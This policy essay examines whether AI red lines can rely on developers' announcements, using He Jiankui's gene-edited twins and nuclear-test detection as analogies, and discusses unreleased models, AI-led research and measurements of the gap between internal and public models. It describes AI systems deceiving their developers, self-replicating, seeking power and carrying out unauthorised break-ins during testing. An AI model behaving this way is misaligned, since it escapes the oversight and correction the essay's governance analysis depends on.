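# Unreleased AI models and red lines that rely on developers' announcements

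## How can a breach of a prohibition reveal itself?

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Rules in China and many other countries prohibited such experiments, but no regulator had caught this one. The public learned of it because He Jiankui wanted recognition. Campaigners now want similar prohibitions, which they call red lines, for artificial intelligence (AI). AI companies also appear to want publicity, since they advertise what their models can do. But they use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before advertising them, and some models never reach the public. How far a red line can rely on developers' announcements depends on what happens during that interval and with the models that are never released.

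### The edited twins

The experiment used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the husband was living with HIV. The girls could pass the change on to their own children, which is a large part of why editing embryos for pregnancy alarmed so many scientists. Chinese ministerial guidance to fertility clinics had prohibited such editing since 2003, although MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) noted that the guidance might not have the force of law.

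The public learned of the project at least ten months after the team first attempted the forbidden step, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The team had applied for ethics approval in March 2017 and met its first couples that June. Its first attempt at a pregnancy had failed by January 2018, a woman was pregnant by April, and the twins were born in October.

Science's *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (2019) describes how Ryan Ferrell, an American public relations specialist, helped He Jiankui prepare a journal paper and an exclusive story for the Associated Press. Both were to appear a month or two after a genome-editing summit in Hong Kong at the end of November. But Nature requires authors to register clinical trials in a public repository before they submit a paper, so on 8 November He Jiankui posted a description of his trial, with genetic data, in a Chinese registry.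 A reporter found the entry and published the story on 25 November. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), He Jiankui then released his own videos on YouTube and the Associated Press ran its report. The leak was a by-product of his search for credit, since a scientist who wanted no paper in Nature would have had no reason to file the entry.

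He Jiankui had both professional and commercial reasons to want the credit. In his ethics application, he predicted the greatest achievement since in vitro fertilisation, and pointed out that in vitro fertilisation had won a Nobel Prize. Science reports that he asked a consultant to find investors for a company in "genetic medical tourism" and talked to a New York fertility doctor about opening a clinic in China. He also had some grounds to expect applause, since more than 60% of the Chinese respondents to a poll he commissioned favoured legalising gene-edited children to treat or prevent disease.

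On the day He Jiankui announced his experiment, 122 Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning him, according to *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* by Zhai, Lei and Qiu, and Nature dropped its review of his paper. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. By then the experiment had produced a third baby. The court found that he and two colleagues had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain", according to Xinhua's *He Jiankui jailed for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). China's health commission also drafted new rules with explicit penalties, which the old ones had lacked.

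Publicity worked in one sense, because the announcement set off an official investigation at once. But Ferrell listed five dozen people outside the study who knew or suspected before the news broke. One of them, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, objected to the experiment when he heard of the pregnancy and then asked to hear no more about it. Some of the others protested to He Jiankui in private. Scientific American reported that Chinese authorities found the team had falsified regulatory documents. Even the announcement left the facts unsettled. A year later, the gene-editing scientist Dana Carroll was still complaining that, as far as he knew, nobody had tested the girls' blood to confirm the edit.

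He Jiankui's case shows that a violator's wish for fame can expose a breach. It is not evidence of how often that happens, because a scientist who edited embryos and kept quiet would not appear in any history of the subject.

### Breaches that leave traces

A nuclear test can reveal itself through radioactive debris, even when the country responsible keeps it secret and other countries do not expect it. On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Five days later an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on special filters, and on 23 September President Truman announced that there had been an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union. Three days before his announcement, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of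 declassified documents on the episode, writes that Soviet leaders had wanted secrecy so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons programme. They did not acknowledge the test even after Truman's statement.

The debris could settle the question only because there were filters to collect it. In 1947 the US military took on the task of detecting foreign nuclear tests, but its interim network began routine operation only in the spring of 1949, a few months before it was needed. Today the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide system of seismic, sound and radiation sensors. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, 94 seismic stations registered the explosion, and the data reached member states before North Korea said anything, according to CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*.

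Physical detection also has a lower limit. The network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. In June 2020 it recorded two very small seismic events in China, twelve seconds apart. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the United States has since accused China of conducting a nuclear test that day. The head of the organisation replied that the events were far too small for the data to show what caused them (CTBTO, 2026). The treaty provides further means of checking, but they become available only when it enters into force, which requires nine more states to ratify it.

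The twins and the bomb can both be called self-revealing breaches, violations that become public because the violator announces them or because nobody could hide the act. A self-revealing restraint is a prohibition that relies on breaches becoming public in this way, with little inspection. Debris and shock waves expose even a state that wanted to keep its explosion secret, provided the explosion is large enough and someone has built the sensors. Announcement, by contrast, exposes only violators who want to talk, or who, like He Jiankui, leave a trail while preparing to announce what they did.

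Radioactive dust can reveal a nuclear test, but AI has no obvious counterpart. A large data centre and its electricity consumption are hard to hide, but observers cannot tell from them what the model running inside can do. To learn most things about a model's abilities, outsiders have to hear from somebody who has used it.

### What an announcement requires

A developer's announcement reveals a breach when the developer knows what it has done, benefits from disclosing it, and says enough for others to recognise the breach.

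He Jiankui plainly met the first, since his team sequenced the embryos' DNA and ran genetic tests during pregnancy. An AI developer may not meet it. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers of many current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given limit, because the workings of the models are opaque. The essay is concerned with proof in advance, but the same opacity matters afterwards. A company that cannot tell how its model will behave may cross a line on behaviour without noticing, and so be unable to announce the breach.

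The second condition requires only that violators expect to gain from announcing the breach. He Jiankui went public because he believed he would gain, but he lost his post and his freedom as a result. Such penalties make it harder to enforce a ban through publicity. Harsher ones should deter more people from committing a breach, but they should also make those who go ahead less likely to announce it. MIT Technology Review described a fear that researchers would repeat He's experiment secretly in a country with lax oversight.

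The gene-editing case met the third condition unusually easily. If it was true that twins had been edited as embryos, any reader could tell without further tests that someone had crossed the line. Breaches of some AI prohibitions might be as easy to recognise. The essay on global red lines suggests that a ban on a system copying itself without human approval could have a fairly clear technical definition, while a ban on a system "unduly" increasing its power would need a great deal of work before anyone could test for it. If a prohibition is vague, a developer could describe its model honestly and readers could still disagree about whether there had been a breach.

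### Red lines for AI

In AI governance, a red line is a flat prohibition on an AI behaviour, capability or use, meant to hold whatever the benefit. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree internationally on such lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Five weeks before that deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called in September 2026 for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, but neither the United States nor China signed, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*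 (2026). The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

The campaign's organisers want auditable verification, overseen by an independent body perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that breaches can be discovered without a confession. One signatory, Jennifer Doudna, a co-developer of CRISPR, learned of the gene-edited twins from an email that He Jiankui sent her in the week the news broke. No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, and much of what the public knows about any model comes from the company that made it.

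Relying on developers' announcements seemed tolerable because frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, is a commercial product, and customers do not buy a model they have never heard of. Developers publish scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) because high scores attract users. They also need very large sums from investors, who like to see evidence of progress. Some companies publish unflattering results too. The Global Call's organisers cite developers' own assessments from 2025, in which Anthropic rated the biological misuse risk of its newest models as medium and OpenAI rated its own as high. A company that measures its model, profits from talking about it and publishes its risk rating alongside its marketing seems to meet all three conditions.

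The analogy is imperfect because He Jiankui would have gained no fame from gene-edited twins he kept secret, whereas a company can use a secret model. Whether the company gains more by disclosing the model or staying silent depends on the circumstances.

### Where the public comes in

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public, and outsiders normally see only the last of them.

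| Stage | What happens | Who can use the model | What the public normally knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer fits the model to large amounts of data, then refines its behaviour | The team building it | Little beyond rumour |
| Internal testing | Staff measure what the model can do and look for dangerous abilities | Staff, and sometimes outside testers bound to confidentiality | Usually nothing |
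| Internal deployment | Employees use the model in their own work, such as writing code or doing research | Employees | Usually nothing |
| Limited release | Chosen customers or partners get access | Employees and those partners | Often a first announcement |
| Public release | The company opens the model to customers at large or lets anyone download it | Anyone the company serves | A launch, with scores and often a safety document |

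Internal deployment means making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Limited release means giving access to selected outside partners but not to the public. An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use, whether or not its developer uses it or has disclosed it. A model in limited release is therefore unreleased, even if the press has reported on it.

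Development does not always follow this order. Employees may use an early version while training continues, and a company may skip limited release. It may also stop at internal deployment, and may use the model to build a successor that it launches instead.

Outsiders, then, normally discover a breach when the company gives the model a limited or public release. This is early enough for a rule against releasing a certain kind of model, since the release is itself the breach and anyone can see it. For a rule against building such a model or using it in a certain way, the release may come months after the breach, much as the news from Shenzhen came months after the first embryo transfer. If the company never releases the model, there may be no announcement to reveal the breach.

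## Which proposed AI red lines could be crossed without releasing a model?

In March 2024 AI scientists from China and the West met in Beijing and agreed on five red lines. The meeting belonged to a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists among the signatories Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist, and two Turing Award winners known for their research on neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) are these:

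- Autonomous replication or improvement: a system must not be capable of making copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance".
- Power seeking: a system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Weapons: a system must not make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
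- Cyberattacks: a system must not be capable of attacking computers on its own and causing heavy financial losses or comparable damage.
- Deception: a system must not be capable of consistently misleading the people who design or regulate it about how likely or how able it is to cross the other four lines.

None of these red lines depends on whether the public can use the system. The signatories wanted rules to cover "developed or deployed systems", and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, which came later, also asks developers to answer for systems they "develop or deploy". A model that never leaves the company can therefore breach any of these red lines as written.

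### Abilities, acts and effects

Three of the five red lines prohibit an ability. For example, a model crosses the line on self-copying as soon as training makes it able to copy itself without permission, even if it never does so. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, likewise describes the statement as a call to prohibit the development of such systems. The power-seeking line concerns what a system does, and the weapons line concerns its effect on what people can do.

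Other lists use different wording for similar dangers. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), to which the Beijing signatory Stuart Russell contributed, says that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". This rule prohibits the act, so a model that is able to copy itself doesn't breach it until it does so. Somebody may detect the act from a computer log or the damage it does, but an unused ability shows up only if somebody tests for it. Before release, only the developer's staff and any outsiders they invite can run those tests.

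Russell and his co-authors also distinguish behaviours that an AI system must avoid, whatever its user wants, from ways that the law forbids people to use AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives mass surveillance in public spaces, impersonation and social scoring as examples of prohibited uses. Social scoring means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them better or worse as a result. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics already calls for bans on social scoring and mass surveillance.

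### Where each breach would happen

The table sorts the lines by place. It splits replication from improvement, because the two would look quite different to anyone watching.

| Red line | Act that breaches it | Where the act happens | Who would see it | Would a product launch show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | A model copies itself without human approval and help | The developer's computers, then any machine the copy reaches | Staff who monitor those computers | No |
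| Self-improvement | A model creates an equal or better model without human approval and help | The developer's computers | Research staff | It would show the new model, but not how much of the work people did |
| Power seeking | A model acquires money, computing power or access beyond what its task needs | Usually the developer's or a customer's computers | Staff who check accounts and permissions | No |
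| Deception | A model misleads its designers or regulators about its dangers | Testing and internal use | Possibly nobody | No, since the launch would repeat the mistaken assessment |
| Cyberattacks | A model attacks a computer system and causes serious harm | The attack starts wherever the model runs and ends at the victim | The victim, who may not know that an AI did it | No, though the developer may publish tests of the ability |
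| Weapons assistance | A model gives substantial help to someone designing a weapon | Wherever that person has access to the model | The user, and the developer if it monitors use | Partly, if the developer publishes tests of the ability |
| Social scoring | An authority or company uses AI to rate people and treats them accordingly | The systems of that authority or company | Its officials, and people who learn why they lost a benefit | Only if the supplier advertises this use |
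| Mass surveillance | An operator uses AI to track people in public | Cameras and data networks | The operator, but often not the people it tracks | Only if the supplier advertises this use |
| Undisclosed impersonation | An AI system passes as a human being | Calls, messages and websites | Whoever runs the system, but not the person it fools | Partly, since users can check whether the model admits to being an AI |

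Every red line in the table could be crossed without a public release. For the first four, everything can happen on the developer's own computers. Social scoring, surveillance and impersonation require contact with the public, but the public doesn't have to know about the model, and impersonation works only while the other person is unaware of it. A company could run an impersonation campaign with a model that nobody outside the company has heard of, or supply such a model to a police force under a confidential contract.

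Release matters more for weapons assistance. A model that only employees can use can help only them, or anyone who steals it, design a weapon. Releasing it to millions of people greatly raises the chance that one of them means harm. For this red line, release is close to being the dangerous act, so a developer that tests for the ability and publishes the result beforehand warns the public at about the right time.

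An unreleased model can harm outsiders through cyberattacks, as happened in 2026 when models under test broke into real companies' systems. The Beijing line covers attacks that cause serious losses, so whether those incidents crossed it depends on the damage they did. The World Economic Forum list prohibits any unauthorised break-in.

Deception is the hardest case for red lines that rely on developers' announcements. If a model had consistently misled its developer, the developer could sincerely announce that its tests had found nothing wrong.

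Adding more red lines to the table would not change the pattern much. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that experts discussed at a meeting, though they did not fully agree on specific lines. Autonomous control of critical infrastructure and lethal autonomous weapons are among the areas missing from the table. Both breaches would happen at a customer's site, such as a power company or an army, and could follow a private sale of the model without a public release.

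### What would count as human approval?

Self-improvement by its nature happens inside a developer. The Beijing statement's wording covers "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a model that builds its successor counts, even if it never rewrites itself while running. AI companies already use models for part of the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, a practice known as AI R&D automation. This practice stays within the red line only if humans approve and assist it, and the statement doesn't define approval or assistance.

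Suppose a researcher asks a model to make the training of its successor cheaper. Overnight, the model designs and runs forty experiments, keeps the three changes that worked and writes the code for them. The researcher then reads a one-page summary and accepts the changes. She approved the goal and the result but not the experiments, and she may not understand why the changes work.

If explicit approval means that a person must agree to every step, her company crossed the line overnight. If it means that a person must agree to each change before it goes into the new model, the company complied, provided that accepting a summary counts as agreement. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer a third reading, in which a manager's decision to use AI for research is enough, because someone always makes that decision and hardly any company could then breach the rule.

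The word "assistance" is no easier to interpret. People will supply the chips and electricity for a long time yet, and if that counts as assistance, the line is again almost impossible to cross. But on a strict reading, approval and assistance are both necessary, so a model able to build its successor without help would be over the line even if its developer had given permission. The essay on global red lines drops "assistance" and describes the prohibited act as copying or improving "without human approval", which would allow a fully automated research programme as long as somebody had approved it.

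A workable rule would have to name the decisions that people must make themselves, such as starting a large training run or giving a new model access to the company's systems. It would also have to require evidence that those people understand what they are approving. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to publish measurements of how well people oversee its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little step-by-step instruction. Those measurements are more relevant to whether people understand what they approve than any figure for how much work the agents do.

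### Anthropic's estimate of AI-led research

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post by Anthropic, gives the most direct figure any developer has offered for how much of its AI research and development is led by AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of this work at the company in August, up from under 1% in February. The company published the estimate alongside figures on oversight and on how it divides its computing power, so that outsiders could follow what was happening in the lab.

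The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which judged how far Claude or a person had led the work. Models can rate far more work than people could read, and can repeat the ratings every month. However, this means Claude models are assessing Claude's contribution. If they tend to give a model too much or too little credit, the error will affect every figure in the series, and changing the rater could change the figure even if nobody worked differently. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company.

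The 26% is the share of work that Claude "led", meaning that it was in charge. Claude did not necessarily do that work alone, and the figure doesn't measure how much faster research went or how much Claude contributed to work that people led. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, so a test based on who writes the code would suggest that AI had already taken over most of the work, rather than about a quarter. Neither figure measures human approval, since a company could report the same numbers whether people checked every step of the work or none of it.

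In February 2026, Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did so well on most of the company's tests of autonomy that they were no longer informative. Anthropic then relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether the model could automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, according to a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Eleven employees said the model could not take over such a job within three months and five said it could or probably could, according to a commenter on the LessWrong forum, who objected that Anthropic went back to question only the five. Anthropic concluded that the model could not automate these jobs. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about risk, partly because of the survey's size and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility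 that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

### Why a rising share has no crossing date

The share of projects led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, with Claude leading a few more each week. No single project turns permitted assistance into prohibited self-improvement, so a crossing could not be dated to a particular day, as it could when He Jiankui's team transferred an edited embryo.

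Regulators could set the limit at a number such as 50%, but they would then have to work out when the share reached it, and the two published figures are consistent with very different dates. A straight line through them reaches 50% around February 2027. If the share instead kept doubling at the average pace those figures imply, roughly every five or six weeks, it would have reached 50% in September 2026. More frequent measurements would narrow the gap, but disagreement among raters over a few per cent of the work could still move the date by weeks. During those weeks, a developer that wanted to stay below the limit could describe a borderline project as led by a person.

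Anthropic's safety policy contains a real example of a numerical threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two conditions. Overall progress in capabilities must be running, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. The threshold is an early warning, not a red line, but anyone trying to enforce a red line on self-improvement would face the same measurement problem.

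In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the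 assessment, thought the evidence showed that the threshold had already been crossed.

Competent people with a numerical definition therefore disagreed about whether the line had already been crossed or would be crossed later. Much of the disagreement came from the wide range of the estimates. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's team spent 11 weeks on its study, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. The finding that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was also tentative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds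 that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders cannot redo the calculation.

When the date of a crossing is uncertain, the developer has some discretion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz expects that if a leading company's model technically crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way, the company would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it was technically below the limit. In both cases, the company would be relying on its own judgement rather than the published number.

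### The dispute over lines already crossed

*Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, an essay on LessWrong from early 2026, argues that AI developers are already past several red lines. It describes a pattern in which a capability arrives and deployment continues while people argue about definitions. Its best evidence on autonomy is Anthropic's admission that most of its automated tests could no longer help rule out a higher level of danger in Opus 4.6. The essay also notes that OpenAI treated a model as highly capable in biology and chemistry while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

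This argument is stronger than it first appears because the Beijing statement puts the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. A company whose tests no longer give useful evidence has not met that burden. But the line itself, as worded, is crossed only if a model can replicate, and failing to prove that it can't does not show that it can. The essay shows more clearly that developers could no longer rule out a crossing than that one occurred.

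The case against is strongest where crossing a red line would require something an AI system lacks. One critic of the essay argued that chemical weapons require controlled ingredients, specialised equipment and practical laboratory skill, none of which a chatbot provides. He cited the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $30 million on its production plant in the early 1990s. The essay's author replied that a small group could buy the equipment for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and the critic answered that such equipment would produce far too little for a mass attack. They were partly arguing about different things, since the Beijing line covers help with designing a weapon and the critic was mostly describing how hard it is to make chemical weapons in quantity.

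Anthropic's position is that no one has achieved full AI self-improvement. *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 essay, describes a remaining gap between current AI and a system that could design its own successor autonomously. People at the company still supervise the work that Claude leads. This is a good answer to the charge that Claude improves itself without any human involvement, but a weaker one under the strict reading of the Beijing line, which would cover a model that could improve itself without those people. The share of supervised work a model does cannot establish whether it has that ability.

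Karl von Wendt, whose earlier writing the LessWrong essay cites, replied that red lines should be specific rules for developers' decisions, such as how much computing power they may use in training or which safety tests they must run, rather than alarms that go off when a capability appears. The Beijing signatories similarly asked governments to register training runs above a set size. Because a training run starts on a particular day, a breach of such a rule would have a clear date. But the run would take place on the developer's own computers, so outsiders might not learn that the company had failed to register it.

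## How much stronger are the models that companies keep inside?

How much can go wrong before a breach comes to light depends partly on how long a company has an unreleased model to itself and how much more capable that model is than any the public can use. The internal–public gap is the difference in capability between a company's strongest internal model and the strongest model it offers the public. Researchers express it in months of progress or in points on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score to compare models over time. Most of the usable figures come from Anthropic, and those for its own gap in 2026 range from about one month of progress to about six.

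### From first use to release

OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. During those seven months the company refined the model's behaviour and tested it for dangers, while the public had only the weaker GPT-3.5 models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text but does not make it a usable assistant, so the finished product was held back for less than seven months.

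According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find and exploit software flaws, employees could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Signs during training had worried the company enough that it first held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but gave access only to a small number of partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work.

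The public waited longer, until 9 June, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, fifteen weeks after employees had started using Mythos Preview. Anthropic (2026) released this new model in two configurations. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block tasks in risky fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 is the same model without them. A launch can therefore close the gap between internal and public models in most fields, but the gap can remain in the fields that worry people most.

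The gap between internal and public models can also reopen after a release. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). For almost three weeks, the public could use only an older generation of Claude.

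The seven months for GPT-4 and the six weeks for Mythos Preview are not comparable, because the first period starts at the end of pretraining and the second starts when employees got access. Counting from employee access suits a red line on acts or uses. For a red line on abilities, the count should start during training, which for Mythos Preview means some time before 24 February.

Developers may have a fair idea of a model's strength at that earlier point. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that researchers can use a model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, to forecast how strong it will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's record of this measure after OpenAI published its own.

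### Model 2

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses the dangers of its models, including internal ones. Anthropic called the model "Model 2" and wrote that it had no current plans to release it.

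Anthropic employees were already using Model 2 "heavily", along with Mythos 5, to write code, run agents and generate data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic found Model 2 noticeably better for many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6, its best model in early February, to Mythos Preview. As a precaution, the company had first allowed Model 2 only in parts of its operations with better controls.

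Anthropic gave a reason unrelated to danger for not releasing Model 2. The company told Axios that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic might worry that releasing it would help competitors advance. These are guesses, and Anthropic's explanation is enough to account for the decision, though it leaves open why a version good enough for heavy use at Anthropic was not worth developing into a product.

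Two scores in the risk report give very different impressions of how far ahead Model 2 was. On Anthropic's capability index it was about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which sounds trivial. On CoBench, a test built from problems that had come up in Anthropic's own work and that its staff had already solved, the model has to find the cause of each problem. Mowshowitz gives these results:

| Model | Share of CoBench problems diagnosed |
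|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff entirely would score about 85%. Model 2's score is more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to that level.

### Converting index points into months

Anthropic adapted its index from one designed by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, by giving an older Claude model 130 points and GPT-5 150, so a point has no meaning in itself. A lead can be converted into months by dividing it by the number of points that models have been gaining each year and multiplying by twelve.

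The best score on Epoch AI's public index rose from 150.00, for GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, to 162.48, for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. That is 12.48 points in 306 days, or about 15 points a year. At this rate, Model 2's lead comes to

1.5 ÷ 15 × 12 = 1.2 months.

This calculation takes Model 2's lead from Anthropic's index and the rate of improvement from Epoch's, which uses different benchmarks. This makes little difference here, because Anthropic's own trend lines for its models up to early 2026 rise by between 13.6 and 15.7 points a year. Those rates put Model 2 between 1.1 and 1.3 months ahead.

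The speedup in Anthropic's progress matters more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was 15 points a year, the new one is about 28.5, which shrinks Model 2's lead to 0.6 months, or 19 days, though the model is just as strong. The old rate measures the lead at the pace people were used to, but the new rate is a better guide to how soon Anthropic could release an equally good model to the public.

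Rates measured over a short period can be very misleading. When Anthropic started its trend line at Opus 4.6, the slope was 67.4 points a year, because Mythos Preview had such a large effect on a short line. At that rate, Model 2's lead would amount to eight days of progress.

The lead may also be too small to measure reliably. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, is 161.71, with an uncertainty range of 158.95 to 164.88. That range is about four times as wide as Model 2's lead. Anthropic has internal test results that Epoch lacks, so its uncertainty range may be narrower, but little can be concluded from the difference between a lead of one point and a lead of two.

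A lead measured in months gives little idea of what a model can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes about half the time. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of this horizon. If the same relation held for Anthropic's index today, a lead of 1.5 points would mean a time horizon about 23% longer, and a lead of 8 points would mean one three times as long. Epoch warns that such relations may not stay constant.

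### Why CoBench suggests a larger gap

Model 2 failed on a quarter fewer CoBench problems than Mythos 5 did, which is more than most people would expect from a month of progress. This is partly because Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Removing easy problems makes the differences between strong models look larger.

Suppose staff had collected 200 problems and Mythos Preview reliably solved 100 of them. On the remaining 100, Mythos 5 solves 50 and Model 2 solves 63, a lead of 13 percentage points. If both models also solve the easy 100, they score 75% and 81.5% on the full set, and the lead falls to 6.5 points even though Model 2's abilities are the same.

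The index, by contrast, can understate improvement because it averages over many benchmarks. A model that improves greatly at one kind of work and hardly at all elsewhere gains only a little. Mowshowitz thinks this happened with Model 2. He guesses that Anthropic did not give it a full set of general skills, because it was meant for internal work, and that 1.5 points is therefore an underestimate. An average also hides individual achievements, such as the mathematical proofs that unreleased models produced in 2026.

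Some tests have also become too easy. Anthropic reported this problem with Opus 4.6 and again with Model 2. When two models both get nearly everything right on a benchmark, their scores will be close even if one is much stronger.

On CoBench, Mythos 5 scored 4.5 percentage points lower than the older Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview handled best. Either the newer model is worse at this work, or chance considerably affects the scores. On a test of 100 problems, chance alone could move a score near 50% by up to ten points in either direction, and on a test of 400 by up to five. Model 2's 8-point lead over Mythos Preview therefore suggests that Model 2 is better at this work, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

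CoBench scores also cannot be converted into months, because the conversion requires a rate of progress and the score fell between the two Mythos models.

Other narrow tests also show larger gaps than the general index. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can build an attack on a known weakness, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic announced the model but did not release it to the public, so the gap in this kind of work was probably larger in April 2026 than any general index shows.

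For a red line on self-improvement, CoBench is the more relevant of Anthropic's two measures, because diagnosing faults in AI research is much closer to building a successor than the general benchmarks averaged in the index are. A regulator who looked only at the index would have seen a model one month ahead and might have missed a substantial gain in the ability the red line covered.

### Evidence from other developers

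OpenAI has not given a figure for its model Astra comparable to Anthropic's 1.5 points, but Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its coding product Codex, has described the benefit of having the model early. He wrote on 5 September 2026 that Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available, and that productivity had risen so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post as evidence that leading companies work with tools the rest of the world does not yet have.

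The six months refer to how far some product plans moved, not to the gap between internal and public models. A modestly better model could have had that effect if it removed a particular bottleneck. Sottiaux also had an interest in praising a product his company had just launched. Still, his post is evidence that OpenAI's staff were working with Astra before the public could, and that at least one senior person thought this made a large difference. The delay was at least about three weeks, because Axios was already reporting in mid-August that OpenAI had slowed Astra's release.

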